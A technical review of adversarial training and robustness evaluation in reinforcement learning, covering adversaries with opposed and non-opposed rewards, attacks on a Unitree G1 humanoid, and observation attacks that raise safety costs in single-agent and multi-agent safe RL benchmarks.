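Robey and colleagues start from a zero-sum game, because the attacker seeks exactly the errors that the classifier is trained to avoid. The players' objectives differ only because each player needs its own substitute for the error rate. In a state-adversarial MDP, the agent's return is usually the goal itself, so an adversary that minimises it attacks that goal directly. The argument for different objectives therefore applies to control only when the designer uses the return as a substitute for another goal, such as staying upright.

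Even then, a high worst-case return can limit the number of falls. Suppose no run earns more than G and no run with a fall earns more than F, where F is below G. If the agent's average return is at least v against every permitted adversary, then

probability of a fall ≤ (G − v) / (G − F)

With G = 100, F = 40 and v = 94, the robot falls in at most 10 per cent of runs under any permitted attack. With v = 70, the limit rises to 50 per cent. As in classification, training on the substitute gives a strong guarantee only when the agent does very well on it. Discounting weakens the limit further, because a late fall barely lowers the return. With γ = 0.99 and a constant reward, a fall after 400 steps lowers the return by only 1.8 per cent, so F is almost as large as G.

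In control, the agent needs a reward with many terms but the adversary may not, which is one reason to give the adversary a separate reward. A policy-gradient method doesn't have to differentiate the reward, so the adversary can learn from a reward of 1 when the agent falls and 0 otherwise. The agent can't learn to walk from the negative of that reward, because standing still would maximize it.

However, researchers who train robots against opposed rewards more often complain that the adversary is too strong. *Taming the Adversary* (2026), which concerns external forces on a robot, notes that a zero-sum adversary can learn faster than the agent, producing overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. The observation adversary that made HalfCheetah run backwards also had an opposed reward. These adversaries were clearly good at lowering the return, but they may still have missed attacks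 that cause falls. These examples therefore don't refute the weak-adversary argument, though they show that opposed rewards don't generally make an adversary harmless.

### Opponents that mislead by their own behaviour

Two-player games were the first setting in which researchers closely studied adversaries whose rewards were not exactly opposed to the agent's. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) pointed out that an attacker usually can't edit what another agent sees. A pedestrian, for example, can't change the pixels in a car's camera but can move in a way that confuses the car. They trained opponents to do this in simulated contests between robots, where the agent saw its own joints and its opponent's. The adversary created unusual but real situations, so the agent's observations were true and were not perturbed in the sense of B(s).

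In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker to reach a line. The runner had learned by playing against old versions of its opponent, and training in these games took 680 million to 1,360 million steps. The adversary, playing as the blocker, trained for 20 million steps against the runner, whose policy was held fixed. The adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground while the runner failed to reach the line. Gleave and colleagues then replaced the runner's view of the opponent with a fixed, typical starting position.

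| Opponent | Opponent's wins, runner sees it | Opponent's wins, runner doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Without the information, the runner did worse against an ordinary blocker but won almost every game against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed, and hardly at all by blocking. Opponents that moved randomly or lay still won less than 1 per cent of these games, so unusual behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner.

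Gleave and colleagues rewarded the adversary for winning and penalised it for losing or drawing. In a zero-sum game, an adversary that maximises its own reward also minimises the agent's. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, observed that this isn't true of most real games. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, a player earns extra reward for gathering resources, which needn't hurt the other player. Their adversary therefore maximises the difference V₂ − V₁ between its own return and the agent's, which requires knowing the agent's reward at each step.

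In Sumo Ants, where two four-legged robots try to push each other out of a ring, both players receive −1,000 for a draw. The table shows how this affects three possible objectives.

| Result for the adversary | Its own reward | Negative of the agent's reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Draw | −1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Loss | −1,000 | −1,000 | −2,000 |

Turning a loss into a draw does not change an adversary's own reward, but it raises the difference between that reward and its opponent's by 2,000. In the experiments, an adversary trained to maximise this difference learned to jump out of the ring before touching its opponent, which the rules count as a draw, and it avoided losing in about 88 per cent of games. In StarCraft II, the difference-maximising adversary won 98 per cent of games, while one trained with Gleave and colleagues' method won 31 per cent.

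The learning algorithm adapts PPO. Since the agent is frozen, both returns depend only on the adversary's policy, and the adversary trains one value network for each. Let A₂ and A₁ be an action's advantages for the adversary and the agent, with ρ and c as in ordinary PPO. Each update maximises the average of

min( ρA₂, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) A₂ ) − min( ρA₁, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) A₁ )

Guo and colleagues derive this from an update that provably never lowers V₂ − V₁, but the proof doesn't cover the clipped formula, and the minus sign reverses the clipping in the second half. Suppose c = 0.2 and an action hurts the agent, with A₁ = −1. Ordinary PPO stops rewarding an increase in a useful action's probability once ρ reaches 1.2, but here the second half contributes ρ, which keeps growing, so it doesn't limit how far one update can go. Ordinary PPO with the reward r₂ − r₁ would optimize the same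 objective and keep the limit.

The supplement to the same paper tests an adversary trained with only the second half of the formula and little else changed, so that it minimises the agent's return and ignores its own. In the two sumo games, this adversary was about as good as the full version, or better, at preventing the agent from winning. It won fewer games itself because, as the table shows, it receives the same reward for a draw as for a win. In StarCraft II, it never won or drew a game. The players start in opposite corners of a large map, and an adversary has to build an army before it can do any harm. The full version learned to do so from its own reward for gathering resources, but the agent's reward gave this adversary almost nothing to learn from at the start.

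The StarCraft result is the clearest case of an opposed reward producing a weak adversary, but the cause differs from the one Robey and colleagues identified. The adversary had a reasonable goal but failed because it couldn't find a way to achieve it. An adversary that alters observations can influence the agent from the first step, so it's less likely to have this problem.

### A humanoid robot attacked at chosen moments

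In *Keep on Going*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) applied these ideas to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 powered joints. They argue that a zero-sum attacker may stop improving, so that the agent overfits to a weak adversary. They use the difference objective and two-advantage formula of Guo and colleagues.

In simulation, the robot learned to walk at a commanded speed over uneven ground and to copy recorded human movements, including dances. For walking, it used a map of ground heights at 121 points in a one-metre square around it. The walking reward combined speed tracking with terms for smooth actions and for staying within the robot's limits, so it is the kind of reward the weak-adversary argument is about.

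The adversary sees everything the agent sees, along with information available only in the simulator, such as the robot's true speed. On the walking task, at each step it can:

- add errors to the robot's readings of its own body, and shift or rescale the height map
- alter the agent's chosen action, the stiffness and damping of the joint controllers, and the joint torques
- switch the whole attack on (b = 1) or off (b = 0)

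The attack therefore covers observations and actions together. The adversary's failure reward is

R = c₁ × [1 if the robot falls] + c₂ × (roll² + pitch²) + c₃ × (ωₓ² + ω_y²) + c₄ × v_z²

where roll and pitch measure how far the body tilts, ωₓ and ω_y are the speeds at which it rotates in those directions, v_z is its vertical speed, and the c's are weights. The adversary pays a price λ for every step it attacks. Its objective also subtracts the agent's return, so in effect it receives R − λb − r at each step, where r is the agent's reward. It is a general-sum adversary, but a partly opposed one.

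The extra terms let the adversary learn before it has caused any falls, but they also make R only a proxy for causing falls. If a fall were worth 10 and keeping the robot wobbling were worth 0.1 per step, an adversary with 200 steps left could earn 20 by never letting the robot fall. Whether R favours falls therefore depends on the weights, as it does for a return-minimising adversary.

The penalty λ for attacking determines when the adversary attacks. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the adversary receives a reward of 10 for a fall. If the best attack on flat ground raises the chance of a fall by half a percentage point, it adds only 0.05 to the expected reward, which is less than the penalty, so the adversary doesn't attack. If the same attack at the foot of a staircase raises the chance by 20 points, it adds 2, and the adversary attacks.

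Training starts with an agent that can already walk and an adversary with random weights. The two then take turns training, for several rounds each. Starting with a competent agent avoids the collapse that can occur when an untrained agent faces a strong adversary. An extra penalty keeps the adversary's network smooth so that its attacks resemble realistic errors.

Much as the example suggests, the trained adversary left the robot alone on flat ground and attacked a few times as the robot reached the stairs, which was enough to make it fall. The adversary attacked more often on difficult terrain and during dances than during simple walking.

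The conference version of *Keep on Going* compares three training methods under two kinds of disturbance. Domain randomisation adds random disturbances from the same ranges that the adversary uses.

| Training method | Success under random disturbances | Success under the selective adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | 94.4% | 0% |
| Selective adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% |

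Random training did not protect the agent against deliberate attacks, which agrees with the Hopper and Walker2d results on noise. The agent's 95.7 per cent success rate was measured against the type of attack it trained on, so a different attack might do more damage.

Adversarial training didn't make the robot worse at its ordinary task. Without disturbances, its average speed error was 0.19 metres per second, compared with 0.25 for a robot trained with domain randomisation. An earlier version of the paper reported 0.195 and 0.206, a gap of 5 per cent instead of 24 per cent, so the size of this benefit is uncertain.

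To test the effect of timing, Zhang, Cao and colleagues also trained agents against an adversary that attacked at every step. These agents lost reward faster than agents trained against the selective adversary as the permitted attack size increased. On undisturbed ground, they earned less reward than agents trained with random disturbances. The persistent adversary did more damage, but it kept the agent in unusual states all the time, which made the agent too cautious.

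The attack penalty λ has to be neither too low nor too high. On the movement-copying task, the share of attacked steps fell steadily as λ increased from 0.001 to 10. The agent's reward rose until λ reached 0.1, then dropped because an adversary that rarely attacks gives the agent too little to practise on.

They then tested walking on the real robot, with 20 trials per terrain for each policy.

| Terrain | Domain randomisation | Selective adversary |
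|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Over 100 trials, successes rose from 64 to 90, a relative increase of about 40 per cent. With 20 trials per cell, the gains on slopes and stairs are unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.03 and 0.02 in Fisher's exact test), while each of the other three could be. Some of the falls came from real observation errors. The ridges where two sections of terrain met were too thin for the height map to show, and the robot trained with random disturbances often tripped on them. In a separate test, a robot trained with random disturbances lost its balance 26 seconds into a 48-second dance, while the adversarially trained one finished.

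### What produced the improvement

These results from a real machine are strong evidence for adversarial training but much weaker evidence for the failure reward. The main comparison is with random disturbances, so an adversary with an opposed reward might have produced much of the same gain. The comparison between selective and persistent attacks tests the timing of attacks, and a designer could get that benefit without a failure reward by giving the adversary the reward −r − λb. The game would still be general-sum, but only because of the penalty λb.

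A direct test would be to train two copies of the same agent, one against an adversary rewarded with −r and the other against an adversary rewarded with R, then attack both trained agents with new adversaries of each kind. The two training adversaries would have the same perturbation penalty and perturbation sets. The LunarLander experiment with RRL-Stack came close to this design, but it varied how solvable the task had to remain, and its adversary delayed actions instead of altering observations.

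Guo and colleagues retrained each agent on an equal mix of ordinary games and games against one of two adversaries. One adversary maximised its own reward, and the other maximised the difference between its reward and the agent's. The table gives the percentage of games that the agent won or drew. Each entry in the last two columns gives the result against the own-reward adversary, then the result against the difference adversary.

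| Game | Before retraining, against difference adversary | Retrained against own-reward adversary | Retrained against difference adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 26 | 73 / 35 | 66 / 68 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 30 | 91 / 86 | 94 / 93 |
| Sumo Humans | 63 | 80 / 71 | 82 / 90 |
| Sumo Ants | 97 | 93 / 91 | 91 / 98 |
| StarCraft II | 2 | 87 / 4 | 99 / 89 |

In StarCraft II, the agent trained against the difference adversary could handle both adversaries, while the other agent could handle only the one it had trained against. The other games show the same pattern more weakly, except Sumo Ants, where the agent rarely lost. The adversary's objective can therefore strongly affect the agent trained against it. But the better adversary also tried to lower the agent's return, so the experiment supports adding that goal to an adversary that lacks it and gives no support for removing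 it from others. The agents were also tested only against adversaries that existed when retraining ended. When Gleave and colleagues retrained an agent in this way and repeated their attack, they found a new adversary that beat it.

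## Measuring robustness against adversaries with different aims

An agent's robustness score depends on the adversary, and changing the adversary can reverse the ranking of two agents. Consider a simulated car that drives in circles and incurs a safety cost of 1 for every step outside a marked region. One defence trains the car under attacks that maximise this cost. Another adds a smoothness penalty based on the false readings that such attacks produce. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* reports that, under a cost-maximising attack, the attack-trained car had an average cost of 1.4 per run and the penalised car 91. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked released versions of both cars with a different method, and the attack-trained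 car had a cost of 65 and the penalised car 0.8.

Fan and colleagues doubled the perturbation radius from 0.05 to 0.10. Their adversary had 20 recorded runs and a copy of the task to practise in, whereas the earlier attack used the car's own networks. They also tested one car per defence instead of five. Any of these differences could explain the reversal, so a robustness score means little unless the reader knows the adversary's aim, budget and information.

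### What each attack optimises

Most papers on altered observations use some of the following attacks, which Sun and colleagues compare.

| Attack | What it optimises | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal action difference (MAD) | largest change in the agent's action probabilities at this step | the agent's policy network |
| Robust Sarsa | lowest estimated value of the agent's action at this step | the policy network and a value function learned from the agent's runs |
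| Learned adversary | lowest total return over the whole run | the agent's rewards and the ability to run the agent |
| Director and actor | lowest total return over the whole run | the agent's rewards and its policy network |

Only the last two have the zero-sum objective. MAD does not use reward, and robust Sarsa estimates the value of each action as if no attacks would follow it. Sun and colleagues prove that both types of attack can fail to find the worst case.

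Suppose an agent can leave a building with 6 points or enter a room with two doors, one worth 10 points and the other worth nothing. Without an attack, it enters the room with probability 0.7 and then picks the good door with probability 0.9, so entering is worth 9. The adversary can shift the first probability by 0.3 and the second by 0.5. Robust Sarsa pushes the agent towards leaving because 6 is less than 9, which lowers the probability of entering to 0.4. If the agent does enter, the attack lowers the room's value to 4, so the agent averages 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.2. The best attack sends the agent into the room every time, for an average return of 4.

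On HalfCheetah, the learned adversary did the most damage, cutting an ordinary PPO agent's return to −660, compared with −356 for the director-actor attack and 1,836 for MAD. On Ant, the director-actor attack did far more damage than the learned adversary, cutting the return to −2,580, compared with −872.

Adding an attack to the suite can also overturn an earlier finding that an agent is robust. Zhang and colleagues trained agents with memory, a learned adversary and a smoothness penalty. These agents scored at least 3,765 on Ant and 3,239 on Walker2d under every attack in the original tests. The director-actor attack reduced these scores to 220 and 1,224.

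An agent can appear robust because the attack searched poorly for harmful perturbations. In the Atari game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the learned adversary had to search over whole images. It found almost no harmful perturbations and left one agent with a score of 20. With the same perturbation radius and number of training steps, the director-actor attack drove the score to −21.

### The strongest of many adversaries

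Adversaries trained with PPO vary as much as agents do, so testing against a single one is poor evidence of robustness. For each MuJoCo agent, Sun and colleagues trained 50 director-actor adversaries with different settings and reported the agent's lowest return. For the robust Sarsa attack, they trained 30 value functions and kept the most damaging one.

If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of finding a severe weakness, 30 attempts have a 79 per cent chance of finding it at least once, and 50 attempts have a 92 per cent chance. Every agent in a comparison therefore needs to face the same number of attempts, because an agent that faces fewer adversaries will tend to look more robust.

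Picking the lowest of many noisy averages also exaggerates the damage. Suppose 50 adversaries are equally strong, returns have a standard deviation of 500 between runs, and each average covers 50 runs. The lowest average will be about 160 points too low by chance. Rerunning the chosen adversary on fresh episodes removes this bias.

### Harm that leaves the reward intact

All of these tests measure the agent's return, which can miss serious harm. Suppose a car's reward at each step is its speed in metres per second, and it incurs a safety cost of 1 whenever its speed exceeds 1.5. The agent aims for 1.4. If an adversary lowers the speedometer reading by 0.2, the car drives at 1.6. The car's reward then rises by 14 per cent, but it incurs the safety cost at every step.

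A maximin guarantee on reward doesn't prevent this. It promises a return of at least v, and the speeding car earns more than it did before the attack. The guarantee covers safety only if the objective includes the cost. One option is to require the expected cost to stay below a limit under every permitted adversary. Another is to subtract the cost from the reward with a weight λ. If the combined return is then at least v against every adversary and the reward part can never exceed G,

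expected cost ≤ (G − v) / λ

With G = 100, v = 80 and λ = 10, the expected cost is at most 2. An adversary that minimizes this combined reward benefits from causing violations, so the failure to account for them comes from leaving out the cost rather than from the zero-sum form.

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* also explains why a well-trained safe agent can be easy to push over its cost limit. If breaking the limit would earn more reward, the best safe policy has an expected cost exactly at the limit, because a policy below it could earn more by following a riskier plan on a small fraction of runs. Any attack that raises the best safe policy's expected cost therefore makes it unsafe.

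At each step, the paper's cost-maximising and reward-maximising attacks search B(s) using the agent's learned estimates of future cost and reward. In the Run tasks, the robot must move fast between two boundaries without exceeding a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the safe region. The radius ε was 0.05 for the cars and 0.025 for the other robots. Each cell gives the reward, then the safety cost.

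| Task | No attack | Cost-maximising attack | Reward-maximising attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 0.2 | 625 / 184 | 625 / 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 0 | 340 / 79 | 359 / 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 1.3 | 693 / 66 | 714 / 121 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 248 / 39 | 296 / 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 153 / 24 | 122 / 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 186 / 67 | 232 / 81 |

The reward-maximising attack raised both reward and cost on four of the six tasks. On the other two, Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, the reward fell sharply, so an operator who watched only the reward would have noticed something wrong. MAD lowered the reward but often caused few violations, probably because an agent that performs badly avoids the risky, rewarding states. On Car-Circle, MAD raised the cost less than random noise did.

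The reward-maximising attack caused more cost than the cost-maximising attack on Ant-Run, Car-Circle and Ant-Circle, so the cost-maximising attack did not find the worst case on those tasks. Like robust Sarsa, the cost-maximising attack relies on value estimates that don't account for later attacks.

An attacker can find such readings without seeing inside the agent. The adversary of Fan and colleagues learns three models from the recorded safe runs and its own practice:

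- a score that separates states in the safe runs from states that a practice agent visits
- a prediction of the next reading after each action
- a stand-in for the agent's policy

At each step, the attack searches for a false reading that would lead the stand-in to the next state that looks least safe, then shows that reading to the real agent. On the driving simulator MetaDrive, the average cost rose from 0.01 to 11.9, while the return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. The attack also drove a small physical robot off an indoor track in 17 of 19 trials. The robot never left the track in 20 trials without an attack or in 5 with random errors. Better access doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. An attack that used the robot's own cost estimates succeeded in only 3 of 10 trials, because those estimates hardly varied within the permitted radius.

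Total cost can also mislead, because runs that end early have less time to accumulate it. In a drone task, Fan and colleagues raised the radius from 0.01 to 0.20. The cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, but the share of runs that ended early rose from 4 to 94 per cent, which reduced the total cost at the larger radii. A full run of 300 steps at the lower rate has a total cost of about 28, while a run that ends after 60 steps at the higher rate has a total cost of about 16. A safety test should report the cost per step and the share of runs that end early alongside the total.

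### Attacks on part of a team

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied teams in which the adversary alters the readings of only some agents. The remaining agents may react in ways that restore safety, so the attack allows for this. It first picks target actions for the attacked agents by solving

max over a_M of min over v of Q(s, a_M, a_U + v)

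where a_M are the attacked agents' actions, a_U are the other agents' normal actions, v is a limited correction by those other agents, and Q is the team's estimated future cost. It then searches for readings within the radius that bring the attacked agents' actions close to the targets. A second version uses estimated reward for Q.

In one task, six agents jointly control simulated robot hands that turn an object. The table shows results for four training methods when three of the agents are under attack and ε = 0.06. Each cell gives the team's reward, then its safety cost. The single-agent attack maximises estimated cost without accounting for the other agents' reactions.

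| Training method | No attack | Random errors | Single-agent cost attack | Team cost attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526 / 66 | 497 / 129 | 528 / 123 | 538 / 130 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 619 / 0 | 597 / 0 | 624 / 19 | 627 / 21 |
| WCMASAC | 633 / 7 | 610 / 8 | 630 / 21 | 635 / 26 |
| HASAC-Lag | 543 / 27 | 502 / 47 | 547 / 42 | 552 / 47 |

The team attack never lowered the average reward. The small increases are well within one standard deviation, so they don't show that the attack improves performance. For MAPPO-Lag, the team attack caused many violations, while random errors caused none. For MACPO and HASAC-Lag, random errors caused about as many violations as the team attack, but the team attack was harder to notice because it didn't lower the reward.

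Zhu and colleagues also found that their attacks did the most damage at a radius of about 0.06 and sometimes weakened at larger radii. As with the temporally coupled attacks of Liang and colleagues, a drop in damage when the adversary gains more freedom is an easy-to-check sign that the search is failing.

An adversary that attacks a team of agents can have an aim that involves neither reward nor cost. The adversary in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tries to make two groups of agents act independently. It hides the parts of one group's observations that reveal most about the other group's actions. It also alters actions, so its overall effect doesn't isolate the effect of changing observations.

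### When the adversary doesn't know the reward

An outside attacker can usually see whether a robot completes its task, but not the reward it was trained on, which may include terms for effort or contact forces. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives the adversary a surrogate reward of −1 when the agent succeeds, for example by running far enough or reaching a target, and 0 otherwise. The game is zero-sum if the agent is scored on success, but general-sum if it is scored on its training reward.

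An adversary that has never made the agent fail learns nothing from this signal, so Zheng and colleagues add an exploration bonus. They tried four kinds, which reward the adversary for reaching states that its earlier policies rarely reached, drawing the agent towards a chosen weak state (by default, the agent's starting state), visiting states evenly, or acting differently from its earlier policies.

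A bonus can distract the adversary from its real aim, so one variant of the method adjusts the bonus's weight τ after each round. If J is the adversary's return from the surrogate reward,

λ_new = λ − η (J_new − J), τ = 1 / (1 + λ)

Training starts with λ = 0 and τ = 1. If η = 5 and J then falls by 0.1, λ rises to 0.5 and the weight drops to 0.67.

On nine tasks where the agent is rewarded only for the final outcome, an undisturbed agent scored 0.97 on average. An adversary without a bonus cut this to 0.40, and one with a bonus for rarely visited states cut it to 0.28. No bonus worked on every task. On Walker2d, the weak-state bonus reduced the agent's score to −0.04, while the rarely-visited-state bonus reduced it only to 0.63. On HalfCheetah, the weak-state bonus left the score at 0.98, while the rarely-visited-state bonus reduced it to 0.04. An evaluator who tried only the less effective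 bonus on either task could have called the agent robust.

The surrogate can also change which failure the adversary looks for. Against the ordinary PPO agent on HalfCheetah, the adversary without a bonus reduced the average return to 0, whereas the return-minimising adversary made the robot run backwards. This fits the difference in aims, since an adversary that only has to prevent success gains nothing more once the robot stops.

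### Training against error instead of one opponent

Because new adversaries keep defeating agents trained against old ones, some researchers train the agent to limit the damage from false readings in general. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, define the quantity in their title as

V(z) − U(b)

V(z) is the return the agent would expect if its reading z were true and nobody altered later readings. U(b) is the return it can expect under attack, given its belief b about which true state produced the reading. Both are calculated for the same policy.

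Computing U exactly requires the transition probabilities, so the training method uses an approximation:

D(z) = R(z, a) − Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ × expected D(z′)

D is the sum from Belaire and colleagues' earlier regret method, except that it averages over the candidate states, weighted by belief, instead of using the worst one. PPO then subtracts a multiple of D from each action's advantage.

The more successful of two ways to form the belief scores each candidate state by how useful the reading would be to an attacker there. The score is the change the reading would cause in the agent's action probabilities, divided by the change a strong surrogate attack would cause. If two candidates score 0.9 and 0.1, weights proportional to exp(score) give them probabilities of 69 and 31 per cent. Suppose the reward for accelerating is 1 in the state the agent sees, 0 in the first candidate and 0.8 in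 the second. The expected reward is then 0.25, so the error for that step is 0.75. Under the worst-case rule, the error would be 1.

The paper proves that D differs from the true error by at most γKΞ/(1 − γ). K is the highest possible value of V, and Ξ is an upper bound on the difference between the next-state probabilities predicted from the reading and the actual probabilities of the next reading. With γ = 0.99, K = 100 and Ξ = 0.01, the limit is 99, which is nearly the whole range of returns. Most of the evidence for the method therefore has to come from the experiments.

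Under the director-actor attack, the method had the highest return on all four MuJoCo tasks among methods that don't adapt the agent after deployment. Another method, Protected, did better on three of the four, but only after adapting to the attacker over up to 800 complete runs, which would not be feasible for a self-driving car.

Belaire and colleagues trained the attackers for 500 episodes per agent, which is a different protocol from picking the strongest of 50 adversaries. For the main tests, they report returns but no separate safety cost. Their method also makes an assumption about the adversary, because its belief favours states where the reading would change the agent's actions most. An attacker that wants to raise the reward or the safety cost may choose quite different readings.

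### A controlled comparison

The direct test suggested for the humanoid robot's failure reward extends to any set of adversary rewards:

1. Fix the task, the perturbation set B(s), the agent's algorithm and everything the adversary can observe.
2. Train one group of agents against each adversary reward, such as −r, a point for each fall, the safety cost, or −r minus a price for each altered reading. Use the same optimiser, simulator steps and number of settings tried.
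3. Freeze the agents and train new adversaries of every type against every agent, with the same number of attempts each.
4. Run the strongest adversary of each type on fresh episodes and record return, cost per step, falls and run length. Test every agent without an attack as well.

For a fair comparison, the adversaries' rewards need a similar scale, because a learning rate that suits large rewards may not suit small ones. If an adversary rewarded for rare falls gets an exploration bonus, the others should get it too. An opposed adversary can use the agent's value network, as in Nakanishi and colleagues' method, so the experiment should either forbid this or count it as a separate advantage.

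The next table arranges published results in this form. Returns are averages over Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, and higher is better. Sun et al. and Zheng et al. obtained them by running learned adversaries against the same released agents at the same radii. The agents in the second row also had memory and a smoothness penalty. Costs are averages over the six safety tasks above, and lower is better. A dash means that none of these studies reports the combination.

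| Adversary in training | Tested: minimises return | Tested: prevents success | Tested: maximises cost | Tested: maximises reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | return 48 | return 421 | cost 76 | cost 96 |
| Minimises return | return 3,565 | return 3,097 | – | – |
| Prevents success | – | – | – | – |
| Maximises cost | – | – | cost 1.6 | cost 8.0 |
| Maximises reward | – | – | cost 3.2 | cost 2.6 |

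The last two rows come closest to a controlled comparison, because they share a learning algorithm and perturbation sets and differ only in the adversary's aim. Training against the cost-maximising attack gave the lowest cost under that attack, but five times as much (8.0) under the reward-maximising one. Training against the reward-maximising attack gave more even protection. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* points out that an agent that stays within its limit under the most costly attack is safe under every permitted attack. The cost-maximising attack used in practice wasn't the most costly one, since the reward-maximising attack led to a higher cost for the same agent.

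Neither of these adversaries had a reward opposed to the agent's, so the rows can't be used to assess zero-sum training. The return figures can't be used for this either, because the two teams trained their adversaries separately. The success-preventing adversary lowered the robust agents' return further than the return-minimising one did, which could not happen if both had found their best attacks.

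The amount of training required is one obstacle to filling the table. If returns have a standard deviation of 500 between training seeds, detecting a difference of 500 between two groups with 80 per cent probability takes about 16 agents per group. With four training rewards, 16 agents per reward, four test rewards and 50 attempts for each pairing of agent and test reward, a single task requires 12,800 trained adversaries. Ten attempts per pairing would reduce this to 2,560 but would search less thoroughly for the worst case.
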